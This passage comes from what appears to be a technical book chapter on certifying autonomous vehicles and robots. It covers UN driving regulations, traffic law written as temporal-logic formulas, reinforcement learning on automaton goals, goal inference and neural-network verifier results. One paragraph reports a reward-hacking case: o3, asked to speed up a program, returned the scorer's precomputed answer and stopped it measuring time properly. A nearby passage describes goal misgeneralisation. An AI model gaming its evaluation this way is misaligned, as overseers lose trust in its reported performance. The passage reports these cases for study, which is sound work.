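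The United Nations' vehicle standards forum approved rules for a wider group of countries in June 2026. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reported that the forum put identical rules into two international agreements. One of these lets manufacturers sell a vehicle in other member countries without further controls. According to a notice from the United Nations (2026), the regulation under that agreement counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months of 30 July 2026, so it can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

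These rules rely on a safety case, which Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes as a set of claims, arguments and supporting evidence that an authority reviews. Manufacturers must show compliance with traffic rules through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) says the drafts depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on pass-or-fail tests.

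Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes a draft requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". According to Sidley, the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements and mandates no particular technology. A company could therefore use a formula as one of its claims and a model checker's certificate as evidence, or make its whole case in prose. The choice matters more when other countries accept one country's approval, because their officials will rely on a judgement they did not make.

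The United States has no equivalent federal regulation. Its existing vehicle standards must by law be specific and objective, a requirement that formulas would meet more easily than safety cases. But the country's road safety regulator is working on voluntary guidance. Its possible chapters include safety cases and obeying the laws of several jurisdictions, according to summaries from GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The comment period runs until July 2027.

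The same summaries describe problems governments have found in the UN rules. Britain found requirements with no matching assessment, and vice versa. Another British paper considers approving a driving system separately from the vehicle, and warns that the requirements may be hard to split and that suppliers may withhold information. A contract with written assumptions and guarantees is meant for this situation, although it would not make a supplier disclose anything. Japan proposed a review of systems in which one AI model handles everything from perception to decisions, because investigators may be unable to find out why such a system acted as it did.

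### Certifying the driver as well as the machine

Product rules traditionally cover the machine, while a licence covers the person operating it. An autonomous system needs both kinds of check. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, therefore divide such a system into three layers:

- **Reactions:** low-level control, such as holding a lane or braking for an obstacle.
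- **Rules:** specific required behaviour, such as traffic law.
- **Principles:** abstract priorities for situations that the rules do not settle.

A regulator who used this division would have a different job at each layer. At the first, engineers can test reactions much as they test existing control systems. At the second, the rules already exist, but legislators wrote them for people, so someone has to make them precise enough for a tool to use. At the third, the regulator would have to decide which principle prevails when two conflict. A driving examiner can usually leave that decision to the driver's judgement.

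Fisher and colleagues also argue that certification must sometimes consider why a system acted. A car may speed because it has the wrong speed limit in its memory, or because its software has concluded that speeding is the only way to avoid an accident. Both cases could produce the same trace of positions and speeds. A formula could distinguish them only if its atomic propositions included the car's beliefs, as in the checks on the unmanned aircraft's decision-making program.

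In 2020 these researchers thought no one could yet turn written standards into formal specifications that tools can check. That year, another group did this by hand for a small part of German traffic law.

### One rule, from statute to formula

German traffic law generally requires drivers to keep far enough behind the vehicle ahead to stop even if it brakes suddenly. In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020) turned this and eight other motorway rules into formulas in four steps.

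First, they collected the relevant law from the German regulations, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and lawyers' advice. Second, they rewrote each rule as a more exact English sentence that a lawyer could check. The safe-distance rule says that the car must be able to avoid hitting any vehicle ahead in its lane, even if one or several suddenly stop. If another vehicle cuts in, the car has a fixed time to restore the distance.

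The third step was to define the facts that the sentence mentions, such as "in the same lane" and "cutting in". The fourth was to join these facts in metric temporal logic, which adds time windows to the operators of LTL. With shorter names, and with the three seconds that the researchers allowed for recovery, the result is:

G((same_lane ∧ ahead ∧ ¬O[0,3](cut_in ∧ P ¬cut_in)) → safe_distance)

O[0,3] means "at some moment in the last three seconds", and P means "at the previous step". The expression "cut_in ∧ P ¬cut_in" is therefore true at the moment when a cut-in begins. The whole formula means "at every moment, if another vehicle is ahead in the same lane and did not start cutting in during the last three seconds, the car keeps a safe distance from it".

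Most of the legal content is in the definition of "safe_distance", which requires the gap to be greater than

v²/(2b) − u²/(2c) + v × t

Here v is the car's speed, b its strongest braking and t its reaction time, while u and c are the speed and strongest braking of the vehicle ahead. The first term is the distance the car needs to stop once it brakes. The second subtracts the distance the vehicle ahead covers while stopping, and the third adds the distance the car travels before it reacts.

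Maierhofer and colleagues set b to 10 metres per second squared, c to 10.5 and t to 0.3 seconds. If both vehicles are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour), the required gap is 45 − 42.9 + 9, or about 11 metres. With a reaction time of one second, which is more realistic for a person, the gap would be about 32 metres. A car that can brake at only 8 metres per second squared would need about 22 metres with the 0.3-second reaction time.

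The temporal formula is the same in all three cases, because it treats "safe_distance" as a single yes-or-no fact. An auditor who compared only two companies' formulas would miss a threefold difference in following distance. The definitions belong to the labelling function, and the company has to file them along with the formula.

The published definitions also show how a formalisation can go wrong. One rule forbids unnecessary braking, which the paper defines in the form "if the car is decelerating, then …". This counts a car holding a steady speed as braking unnecessarily, because a false "if" part makes the whole statement true. The researchers presumably meant "and". Their test cannot have used the printed version, since about 95 per cent of the vehicles passed. Anyone who tried the definition on a car moving at a steady speed would find the error immediately, but a lawyer who approved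 the English sentence would not have seen it.

### The test on recorded traffic

The researchers checked eight of the nine rules against recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles on German motorways, each lasting several seconds.

| Rule | Vehicles that complied (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 62.92 |
| Do not brake unnecessarily | 94.93 |
| Keep to the speed limits | 77.92 |
| Do not impede traffic | 99.79 |
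| Do not stop | 100 |
| Do not drive faster than traffic to the left | 99.17 |
| Do not reverse or make a U-turn | 100 |
| Leave an emergency lane in congestion | 100 |
| All eight rules | 36.56 |

The ninth rule, about vehicles joining from an access ramp, did not apply because the recorded stretches of road had no ramps. The researchers tested it on a separate scenario, where one vehicle broke the rule and two obeyed it.

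More than a third of drivers failed the safe-distance rule, even though the researchers assumed a reaction time that few people could match. A longer reaction time would have required a larger gap, which could only have lowered the pass rate. The failure rates for the separate rules add up to 65.3 per cent, and 63.4 per cent of vehicles failed at least one rule, so fewer than 2 per cent broke more than one.

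The experiment shows that a program can apply the formulas to real traffic, but not that the formulas match the law, because no court or lawyer judged the same recordings. The 37 per cent who failed the safe-distance rule may all have driven illegally, or the rule may be stricter than a court would be about a gap that is too short for half a second. The perfect scores are even weaker evidence, because no vehicle stopped, reversed or blocked an emergency lane, so the recordings could not show whether those formulas detect violations.

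### The objection from legal interpretation

The legal objection to translating traffic law into formulas is that its rules are not all exact. Prakken (2017), in *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law*, examined Dutch law for features that have long made legal rules hard to model by computer, including exceptions, conflicts between rules, vague or open terms, changes in the law, and the need for common sense.

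Legislators leave the term "appropriate distance" open so that a court can later consider the ice, the traffic and what the driver could see, but anyone writing a formula has to fix the answer beforehand. Maierhofer and colleagues instead argue that traffic rules are imprecise because courts often have to decide cases without good evidence. Autonomous vehicles record their surroundings, so on this view they can follow more exact rules. This is only partly convincing, because a perfect recording can establish that the gap was 11 metres but not whether that was appropriate.

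An exact definition can still conflict with common sense. The motorway formulas treat a car as part of congestion if at least three vehicles ahead in its lane are travelling at 10 kilometres per hour or less. Three maintenance trucks moving that slowly on an otherwise empty road would meet the definition. Any driver could see that this is not a traffic jam, but the emergency-lane rule would still apply to the car behind them.

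Exceptions are difficult because "always" permits only those that the designer has written down. The German distance rule applies "as a rule", while the formula has one exception, for vehicles that cut in. If the vehicle ahead repeatedly crosses the lane marking, each cut-in restarts the three seconds that the car behind has to restore its distance, so it may never have to do so.

### Disputable interpretations

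Defenders of formal rules can reply that the car's software must choose some gap at every moment, so it needs an interpretation of "appropriate" even if nobody has written one down. Making the interpretation explicit lets a lawyer object that 0.3 seconds is too short and lets an engineer calculate what a longer time would do. A lawyer may not be able to tell what the interpretation is when it is implicit in program code or network weights.

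This seems to be the best answer to the problem of open terms, but it makes the formula one party's reading of the law, which a court may reject. A company that has proved its car keeps 11 metres has good evidence about the car, but it could still lose the case. The company could then change the number, and the regulator could check recorded journeys against the new version.

How well a formula interprets the law depends on who helped write it. In a later paper, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff reviewed formalisations covering safe distance, lane changes, overtaking, motorways and intersections. Only two of these took account of court decisions and feedback from lawyers. Most published formulas are engineers' readings of the law, so an auditor should ask for the legal reasoning behind each definition.

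### Priorities and exceptions

A rulebook ranks its rules, so a system can break a minor rule to keep a more important one. Other researchers use logics in which a specific exception can override a general rule without contradicting it. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) describes such a system for the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia. Its developer simulated overtaking manoeuvres and had experts interpret the results, which is closer to a legal test than testing on recordings that nobody has judged.

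Tools can also look for conflicts before anyone ranks the rules. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes turning each traffic rule into a timed automaton (an automaton with clocks) and running the automata in parallel to identify rules that may conflict. Somebody with legal authority still has to settle any conflict the program finds.

A plausible ranking of rules may be legally wrong. According to Fisher and colleagues, German law at the time they wrote did not allow speeding even in a life-threatening situation, on the grounds that nobody may endanger one person to save another. Many people would put saving a life above obeying a speed limit, and a designer who relied on that intuition would have ranked these rules incorrectly for Germany.

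Regulators have already supplied part of a ranking. The 2022 EU regulation gives the protection of human life the highest priority. It forbids a vehicle to put the lives of people outside it below those of people inside. It also forbids weighing lives by personal characteristics when some risk to life is unavoidable. A rulebook could represent the first two requirements directly. The ban on weighing personal characteristics is harder to represent because checking it requires comparing traces.

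### Formalising only part of the law

A more modest reply is to formalise the rules that are already fairly exact, such as speed limits and the ban on reversing on a motorway, and leave the rest to human judgement. Deciding what counts as "appropriate" behaviour around a confused pedestrian takes a great deal of interpretation, and an examiner or a safety case may deal with it better than a formula could.

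*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) found no comprehensive set of formalised traffic rules in the literature. Later work has covered more situations, and the survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) cites attempts to formalise exceptions and to translate traffic rules with language models. But a vehicle that crosses a border needs formulas for each country's law, and any amendment to those laws may require revising the formulas.

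A partial formalisation must also state clearly which rules are missing and where the formulas apply. The German motorway rules assume no intersections and a barrier or similar structure between opposing traffic. Once a car leaves the motorway and enters a town, its compliance with all nine formulas gives the regulator almost no evidence of whether it will give way at the first junction.

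## Training a policy on a formal goal, and inferring a goal from behaviour

Even if a regulator accepts a formula and everyone reads it correctly, premise 5 still requires the formula to constrain the deployed system. When a program synthesises a controller from the formula, the synthesis connects the two. A neural network gets its behaviour from training, so its designers need another way to connect it to the formula. They usually turn the formula into an automaton and reward the network when the automaton accepts.

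### Rewarding acceptance

In reinforcement learning, a program improves a policy by trial and error, using the rewards that its actions earn. To train on an automaton, the designer pairs each state of the world with each state of the automaton. On an eight-by-eight grid, the charging robot's five-state automaton gives 64 × 5 = 320 pairs. One step of training then works like this:

1. The policy receives the current pair and picks an action.
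2. The world moves to its next state.
3. The labelling function translates that state into an input, such as "water".
4. The automaton reads the input and moves to its next state.
5. The robot earns a reward that depends on the automaton's new state.

Yalcinkaya and colleagues, for example, gave their policies a reward of 1 for reaching an accepting state, −1 for reaching a state from which acceptance is impossible, and 0 if time ran out.

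The policy needs the automaton's state as an input because the right action can depend on the past. Suppose a robot is on a bare tile with a charger one step to the east and a drying tile one step to the west. It should go east if it is dry, but if it is wet it should go west to dry off before returning to the charger. A policy whose only input is the current tile has the same action probabilities in both cases. If it goes east 1 per cent of the time and west otherwise, a wet robot fails only 1 per cent of the time, but a dry robot takes about 199 steps on average to reach the charger next to it. With the automaton's state as an input, the dry robot needs one step and the wet robot needs three.

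This kind of training can quietly change the goal. In Yalcinkaya and colleagues' set-up, a run ends as soon as the automaton reaches an accepting state. The charging robot's automaton accepts when the robot first charges dry, but it can still fail later if the robot enters lava. Because training runs end at the first dry charge, they give the robot no reason to avoid lava afterwards. An auditor who reads the five-state table would expect the lava rule to apply for the whole run.

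### Goals that training can guarantee

Even with the right pairs and rewards, no amount of training gives a general guarantee for most LTL goals, as Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*.

They considered a standard guarantee called "probably approximately correct". The designer chooses a tolerance ε and a failure rate δ. In every environment, training must then produce, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples, each one observed step, may depend only on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions. They proved that an LTL formula is learnable in this sense if and only if there is a fixed number H such that the first H steps of any trace settle whether it satisfies the formula. "Stay off lava for 100 steps" meets this condition,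 but "never touch lava" and "eventually charge" do not.

The proof relies on an irreversible event with a tiny, unknown probability. Suppose the robot is in a cell with two levers. Each pull of the first lever opens a door to a charger with probability p, and each pull of the second drops the robot into lava with the same probability. Otherwise nothing happens. The robot doesn't know which lever is which, or how large p is.

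The best policy is to keep pulling the charger lever, which is certain to succeed eventually. But until the robot has seen the door open or the floor drop, the two levers look identical and it can only guess. After N pulls, the chance that it has seen either event is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is one in a million, a robot that has pulled levers 10,000 times has at least a 99 per cent chance of having seen neither.

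Yang and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on the number of samples:

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For a failure rate δ of 5 per cent, N must be about 2,300 samples if p is one in a thousand and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Since p can be as small as we like, no fixed N is enough for every environment. This is true even if the robot can start again after each accident or try any action in any state, because the proof allows both.

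The argument extends to every other undecided formula because each has a trace that can keep repeating while its verdict can still be reversed. For "never touch lava", a robot can circle safely for any length of time and still enter lava afterwards. The proof builds a world around such a trace, with one lever that keeps the verdict good and another that makes it bad.

In experiments with existing learning algorithms, the researchers varied p from one in ten to one in a thousand. As p fell, the algorithms needed many more samples to have a 90 per cent chance of finding a good policy, as the theorem predicts. The results also show that the algorithms work when rare events are not too rare. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every environment, but a policy trained in an ordinary room may still be good.

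### Substitutes and what they change

Designers can get a guarantee back by changing the goal or by assuming more about the world.

The simplest change is to add a deadline. If the robot in the cell must charge within 200 steps and p is one in a million, even the best policy succeeds only 0.02 per cent of the time. Choosing the wrong lever therefore barely lowers the chance of success, and the robot's ignorance no longer matters. But the guarantee covers only 200 steps. A robot that pulls the wrong lever for a million steps has a 63 per cent chance of ending up in lava. An auditor should compare the deadline with how long the machine will run.

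A designer can instead assume that every possible event has a probability of at least, say, one in a thousand. Training can then continue until the robot has very probably seen everything that can happen. The formula stays the same, and the company can file the assumption for the auditor to question. The assumption would be hard to defend for a car, because the worst events on roads are among the rarest. Another approach is to train for as long as the budget allows and report whatever ε the program can prove. Yang and colleagues point out that this ε may be 1, in which case the policy could be as bad as possible.

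Discounting is the most common substitute. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) gives a condition under which a substitute can be learned with a guarantee. For any tolerance, there must be a number of steps H such that any two traces that agree for the first H steps have scores within that tolerance. Suppose the robot earns 1 for success and −1 for failure, with a discount of 0.99. The scores of two traces that agree for 528 steps then differ by at most 0.01. The formula "eventually charge" fails the condition, because two traces can agree for any number of steps and still score 0 and 1. Reward machines meet the condition, as does the variant of temporal logic that Littman and colleagues proposed in 2017.

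The discounted goal can rank policies differently from the formula. Suppose one route takes four steps and reaches the charger 90 per cent of the time, but otherwise ends in lava. Another takes 30 steps and always succeeds. Under the formula, the second route is better because its probability of success is 1 rather than 0.9. With the rewards and discount above, the first route is worth (0.9 − 0.1) × 0.99⁴ = 0.77 and the second is worth 0.99³⁰ = 0.74. A perfectly trained robot would therefore take the first route and end in lava one time in ten. The company could still truthfully report that it trained the robot on the filed automaton, so the auditor should treat the discount as part of the goal and ask for it.

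### One policy for many automata

A network trained on a single automaton has to be retrained when the goal changes. Yalcinkaya and colleagues avoided this in 2024 by giving the automaton to the network as an input. A second network, the encoder, turns the automaton's diagram into a list of 32 numbers, and the policy network combines this list with what it observes. After each step, a program moves the automaton to its new state and removes the parts that no longer matter. It passes the rest back to the encoder, so the policy network always receives an encoding of the remaining task.

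This arrangement is attractive for auditing because the regulator and the network would receive the same automaton. If the regulator tightened a rule, the company could give the new automaton to the network without retraining it. But the network has to respond correctly to automata it has never seen, and a small change to an automaton can call for very different behaviour.

The researchers tested this in Letterworld, a seven-by-seven grid with 12 letters, each on two tiles. A typical task might be to reach A and then B while avoiding C, within 75 steps. They first trained the encoder in a bare environment, where the policy could pick the automaton's inputs directly, and then trained the policy in the grid. Training both at once barely worked, because a policy that starts out acting randomly almost never earns the reward for completing a long task.

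With this preparation, the policies satisfied more than 95 per cent of tasks drawn from the kind they had trained on, and more than 90 per cent of some much longer tasks, with up to ten letters in a row. These are good results for automata that the network had not seen. But the 95 per cent figure counts running out of time and breaking a rule alike as failures. The method also assumes a correct labelling function. In Letterworld, each letter's position is part of the input, but a robot would have to recognise its chargers.

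Yalcinkaya, Lauffer and colleagues later showed, with a proof, how to train the encoder so that two automata receive the same list of numbers exactly when they represent the same task (*Provably Correct Automata Embeddings for Optimal Automata-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). The training pushes two lists apart in proportion to how differently the two automata would reward the same sequence of inputs. If the encoder succeeds, the best policy that reads the lists is as good as the best policy that reads the automata themselves.

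The proof assumes that the encoder is large enough and that its training reaches the optimum. The researchers acknowledge that their training algorithm usually reaches the optimum but is not guaranteed to. They checked the result on sampled automata, including some with 11 to 20 states, although the encoder had trained on automata with at most ten. No two different tasks received the same list. This is good evidence about the encoder, but it does not show that the policy network uses the lists correctly.

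The same paper proves that a policy for many automata is learnable in the "probably approximately correct" sense. This does not contradict the 2021 theorem, because the new result is about discounted reward. The number of samples may also grow with the number of automata the policy has to handle. With ten states, two of them final, and 12 letters, the transition table has 96 entries to fill in, each with ten possible values. That gives 10⁹⁶ tables before removing duplicates, so the bound is finite but has no practical use for a policy that must handle all of them.

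### Inferring a goal from behaviour

Many machines have no written specification, and some specifications that exist may be wrong. In either case, an auditor could try to infer one by watching the machine and asking which specification would explain its behaviour. Researchers developed methods for this mainly so that people could teach robots by demonstration.

Any method that infers a goal from behaviour needs a model of how an agent with a given goal would behave. The model should allow for mistakes, because otherwise a single slip would rule out the true goal. It is usually a maximum-entropy agent, which succeeds at its goal with some probability and is otherwise as random as possible. In a world without chance events, this makes each trace that satisfies the goal more likely than each trace that violates it by a fixed factor. The method then favours goals under which the observed behaviour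 would have been likely.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues used this model in the experiment that recovered the water rule from five demonstrations. If every demonstration satisfies the candidate rule, and random actions would satisfy it with probability q, then each demonstration is 1/q times as likely under that rule as under no rule. Five demonstrations are therefore 2⁵ = 32 times as likely under a rule that random actions satisfy half the time, and 10⁵ = 100,000 times as likely under one that they satisfy a tenth of the time.

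The method therefore prefers the stricter of two rules whenever both fit the same demonstrations. This meant the program had to do the hard calculation of q for only 172 of its 930 candidates. The preference is also a risk, because any accident that the demonstrations share can become part of the inferred goal. If all five happened to stay out of the top row, the method would tend to prefer a candidate that included "never enter the top row".

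A fixed list of candidates must also contain the right rule. For their 2021 paper, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues searched over automata instead, of which there are infinitely many. Their program scores each automaton by adding its size to the "surprise" of the demonstrations, which is the negative logarithm of their probability. Simple automata that make the behaviour unsurprising score best. The search repeats three steps:

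1. Pick a small automaton that agrees with the current list of good and bad example traces.
2. Work out how a maximum-entropy agent with that goal would behave, and find where the demonstrator surprisingly did something else.
3. Take a trace that branches off at that point, change its label from good to bad or from bad to good, and add it to the list.

In the test, wind blew the robot into water, and the robot went to a drying tile before continuing towards a charger. The detour would be surprising if the robot's only goal were to avoid lava and reach a charger, since a shorter route was available. The program therefore marked the shorter route as a bad example and searched for a small automaton that rejected it.

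The researchers ran two versions of the search. In the first, they gave the program the rules about the lava and the charger, and only the opening part of this demonstration. It found a highly probable automaton in fewer than six rounds. In the second, they gave it neither rule, but two complete demonstrations, this one and a direct trip to a charger. Both searches learned that a robot that enters water must visit a drying tile before charging. The second also learned that lava is irreversible, although the robot didn't touch lava in either demonstration. The two runs took about six and nine minutes.

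The program learned a lot from one or two examples, but the researchers helped it. They removed bare tiles from the example traces and merged repeated colours, which steered the search away from automata that count. They also fixed in advance how competent the demonstrator was. An auditor watching an unfamiliar machine would have to guess at these choices.

### Why several automata fit

The automata in that experiment still differed from the true one in what should happen after the robot reached one particular tile. In that grid, with only 15 steps to plan for, the robot could do little once it got there. Many of the candidate automata had the same score, so watching more runs in the same grid would not have distinguished between them.

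The charging robot's table shows how large this problem can be. Suppose every demonstration ends when the robot first charges. The row for "dry, charged" then has no effect on whether the automaton accepts the demonstrations. The row has five entries, and each could lead to any of five states, so there are 5⁵ = 3,125 ways to fill it in. All of the resulting tables accept every demonstration, but some allow the robot to drive into lava after charging.

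Preferring small automata favours the simpler of such tables, but a designer's true goal may include an exception that makes it more complex. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also note that if a goal forbids a colour that never appears in the grid, nobody can learn this from demonstrations there. In his dissertation, Vazquez-Chanlatte therefore looks for a distribution over plausible specifications instead of a single one. The situations where these specifications disagree are probably the most useful output for an auditor, because they are the ones to test next.

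The auditor could create those situations, for example by adding a pool of water near the charger. But the method always returns some specification, even for a machine that has no goal of this kind. For example, it would still infer an automaton for a robot that only heads for the brightest tile, if the chargers were well lit.

### The goal the designer set and the goal the network learned

The brightest-tile robot poses the same problem in training as under observation. If every charger in the training rooms is well lit, "go to the brightest tile" earns the same rewards as "go to a charger". The automaton accepts both policies, and the rewards do not favour the second. The formula records what the designer asked for, but it would not reveal whether the network had learned something else that produced the same results in training.

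In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent trained to play CoinRun, a video game that rewards the player for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it often ran past the coin to the right-hand end. The temporal formula "eventually reach the coin" is about as simple as such formulas get, and it describes the task correctly both in training and after the coin was moved.

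A network can also learn to satisfy the measure of success without achieving the intended goal. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, described such a case in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). It asked OpenAI's o3 model to make a program run faster. The model instead found the answer that the scoring program had already computed, returned it, and stopped the scoring program from measuring the time properly. The task was given in English, without an automaton, but a labelling function can fail in the same way. If a robot is rewarded when its colour sensor reports yellow, a yellow sticker over the lens earns it the same reward as reaching a yellow charger.

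Giving the automaton to the network as an input does not remove the problem, because the policy might respond to the automaton only in the kinds of rooms it trained in, or rely on some feature that usually goes with the right answer. Training in more varied rooms makes this less likely, because a shortcut has to work in all of them for the policy to keep using it. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in some training levels would have separated the two goals. But the designer has to think of varying the coin's position, just as the auditor has to think of adding the pool of water.

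A formula makes such failures easier to detect. The robot's automaton does not depend on the map, so a tester can use it to check the policy's behaviour in thousands of new rooms, including some with dark chargers, and count how often it rejects. If the policy passes in all of 3,000 randomly chosen rooms, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate in rooms like those is below about one in a thousand, but knows much less about other kinds of room.

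## Proving properties of neural networks and their perception

A tester who counts how often the robot's automaton rejects has to know when the robot is really on lava. In a simulator, the tester can check the map, but a real robot has to detect lava with a camera and a neural network, so "never touch lava" protects it only if the network recognises lava. Writing a longer formula would not solve this problem, because engineers have no formula that defines lava in terms of pixels, which is largely why they train a network.

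### The labelling problem

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Specification for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, wrote requirements for a car that parks itself. They thought it hardly reasonable to specify the values inside its object detector, because a neural network has an astronomical number of possible states with no known direct connection to the result. Their main requirement instead compares the detector's output with the car's actual surroundings. If a pedestrian is within a certain distance of the car, the detector must report a pedestrian at almost the same position.

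A tester can check this on pictures that people have already labelled, but the car cannot check it on the road, where it has only the detector's output. The same paper's rule for red lights avoids this problem by referring only to lights the car has sensed. It requires the car to stop within a second of sensing one. An auditor can check that rule from the car's log, but a car whose camera misses every red light also complies with it. For each atomic proposition, the auditor should ask whether it refers to the world or to a sensor's output.

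Even a very accurate detector is likely to make a mistake over a long run. If it is right on 99.9 per cent of pictures and its errors are independent, the chance of no mistake in 1,000 pictures is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. At ten pictures a second, 1,000 pictures take 100 seconds.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because consecutive pictures show almost the same scene. If the error rate stays at 0.1 per cent but the errors come in runs of ten, about 90 per cent of 1,000-step journeys would contain no errors, and in the rest the detector would be wrong for ten steps in a row. An auditor cannot tell from the accuracy figure alone whether a detector's errors are independent or come in runs. Bensalem and colleagues suggest a temporal requirement that separates these cases by allowing the detector to miss an object at most once in any X pictures. With X set to ten, independent errors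 would violate it on fewer than one journey in a hundred, while every run of ten would violate it.

### What a neural-network verifier proves

A neural-network verifier tries to prove that every input in a given region produces an output in a permitted region, whereas a test checks one input at a time.

Suppose that the robot's camera measures a tile's redness, r, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a network with three units turns this into a lava score:

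- a = ReLU(r − 0.8)
- b = ReLU(0.8 − r)
- score = 1 − 2a − 2b

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. The robot treats a tile as lava if the score is above 0.5. If lava produces readings between 0.6 and 1.0, the verifier has to prove that every reading in that range gives a score above 0.5.

One method, constraint solving, searches for a counterexample by treating each ReLU as either on or off. If a is on and b is off, the score falls to 0.5 only when r reaches 1.05. If b is on and a is off, r has to fall to 0.55 for the same drop. Both values of r are outside the range. The two units are never on together, and when both are off, r is 0.8 and the score is 1. No counterexample exists, so the property holds.

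This method is exact, but a network with 300 such units has 2³⁰⁰ on/off combinations, more than 10⁹⁰. Solvers can rule out many combinations at once, but no known algorithm is fast on every network.

The other main method is bound propagation, which calculates a range for each unit from the ranges of its inputs. Here a and b each lie between 0 and 0.2, so the score is at least 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2, which is too low to prove the property. The calculation includes the case where a and b are both 0.2, which no reading can produce.

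Better tools bound each unit's output with a straight-line function of the shared input. For readings between 0.6 and 1.0, a is at most (r − 0.6)/2 and b is at most (1 − r)/2. When the tool adds these bounds, r cancels and leaves 0.2. The score is therefore at least 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6, which proves the property. If such bounds are still too loose, the tool splits the input region and bounds each part separately, a technique called branch and bound. Splitting at 0.8 would also have let the simpler calculation prove the property, because one of the two units is off in each half.

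If lava readings could go as low as 0.5, the verifier would return r = 0.5 as a counterexample, with a score of 0.4. Anyone can confirm this by running the network on that reading. But a proof for the range from 0.6 to 1.0 does not show that real lava always produces readings in that range. If cooled crust reads 0.4, the network gives it a score of 0.2 and the robot drives onto it, even though the proof is still valid.

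### From ACAS Xu to networks with millions of parameters

The best-known early test for verifiers was ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 units in six layers, takes five numbers describing the aircraft's situation, and scores each of five possible advisories. A typical property might forbid advising the aircraft to carry on when another is close and straight ahead. Researchers formulated ten properties. Checking the first four on every network and the other six on one network each makes 186 problems. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some attempts never finished.

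In the 2026 competition, three tools solved all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved 139 of the properties people had written for these networks and found counterexamples to the other 47, about a quarter of the total.

VNN-COMP has run every year since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in 2025. Thirteen tools entered in 2026. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. The table shows some of its results.

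| Network's task | Parameters | Property | Proved | Counter­example | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Advice is acceptable throughout a range of situations | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classify sentences sent to a chatbot | 4,000 | Rewording does not change the class | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Estimate the remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000–262,000 | Estimate is stable, moves in the right direction or stays in an expected range | 45 | 17 | 0 |
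| Recognise traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | Small changes to the picture do not change the sign | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classify everyday images (VGG-16) | 138 million | Changes to one or more pixels do not change the class | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard its properties are to prove. The tool proved every property of the network with 138 million parameters but none of the properties of the much smaller traffic-sign networks, though most of those properties were false. Overall, it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 per cent. That figure slightly overstates what the field can do, because almost a third of the problems came from the sentence benchmark, whose networks are tiny. Those networks take as input lists of numbers that a separate language model produces from the sentences, and the proofs do not cover the language model.

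Accuracy falls when a network has to be right for a whole region of inputs. One network in the competition classified 83.5 per cent of its test pictures correctly. When each colour value in a picture could change by up to two steps out of 255, α,β-CROWN could prove the network correct for only 66.0 per cent, even though its designers had trained it to make such proofs easier.

### Wrong answers from verifiers

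A verifier is unsound if it can report that a property holds when it does not. In the main track, the organisers marked at least one answer as incorrect for eight of the thirteen tools, including the winner, which had one. The count includes claimed violations that came without a valid counterexample, so not all of them were false proofs. One tool had 955 incorrect answers, and its developer says a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples produced invalid ones.

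The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, impressively gave no incorrect answers, although its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. An auditor would still want each proof backed by evidence that does not depend on trusting the program, but for now such evidence is usually missing. Ladner and colleagues describe compulsory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition, whereas the hardware competition already requires certificates for most of its results.

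Rounding causes a further problem, because a verifier analyses an exact mathematical network and a real computer runs an approximation of it. As with any model checker, the proof applies only to the model analysed. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, found that none of the verifiers they tested was sound for deployed networks.

### From one picture to a whole journey

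Most properties in the competition concern local robustness. A network is locally robust around an input x* if every input within a small distance ε of x* gets the same class as x*. Unlike "never touch lava", this property covers only one picture and its near neighbours, while the robot will take thousands of pictures that nobody has verified. If the network mistakes x* for bare floor, a robustness proof shows that it makes the same mistake on all the neighbours. The property also does not cover what the robot does with the resulting class.

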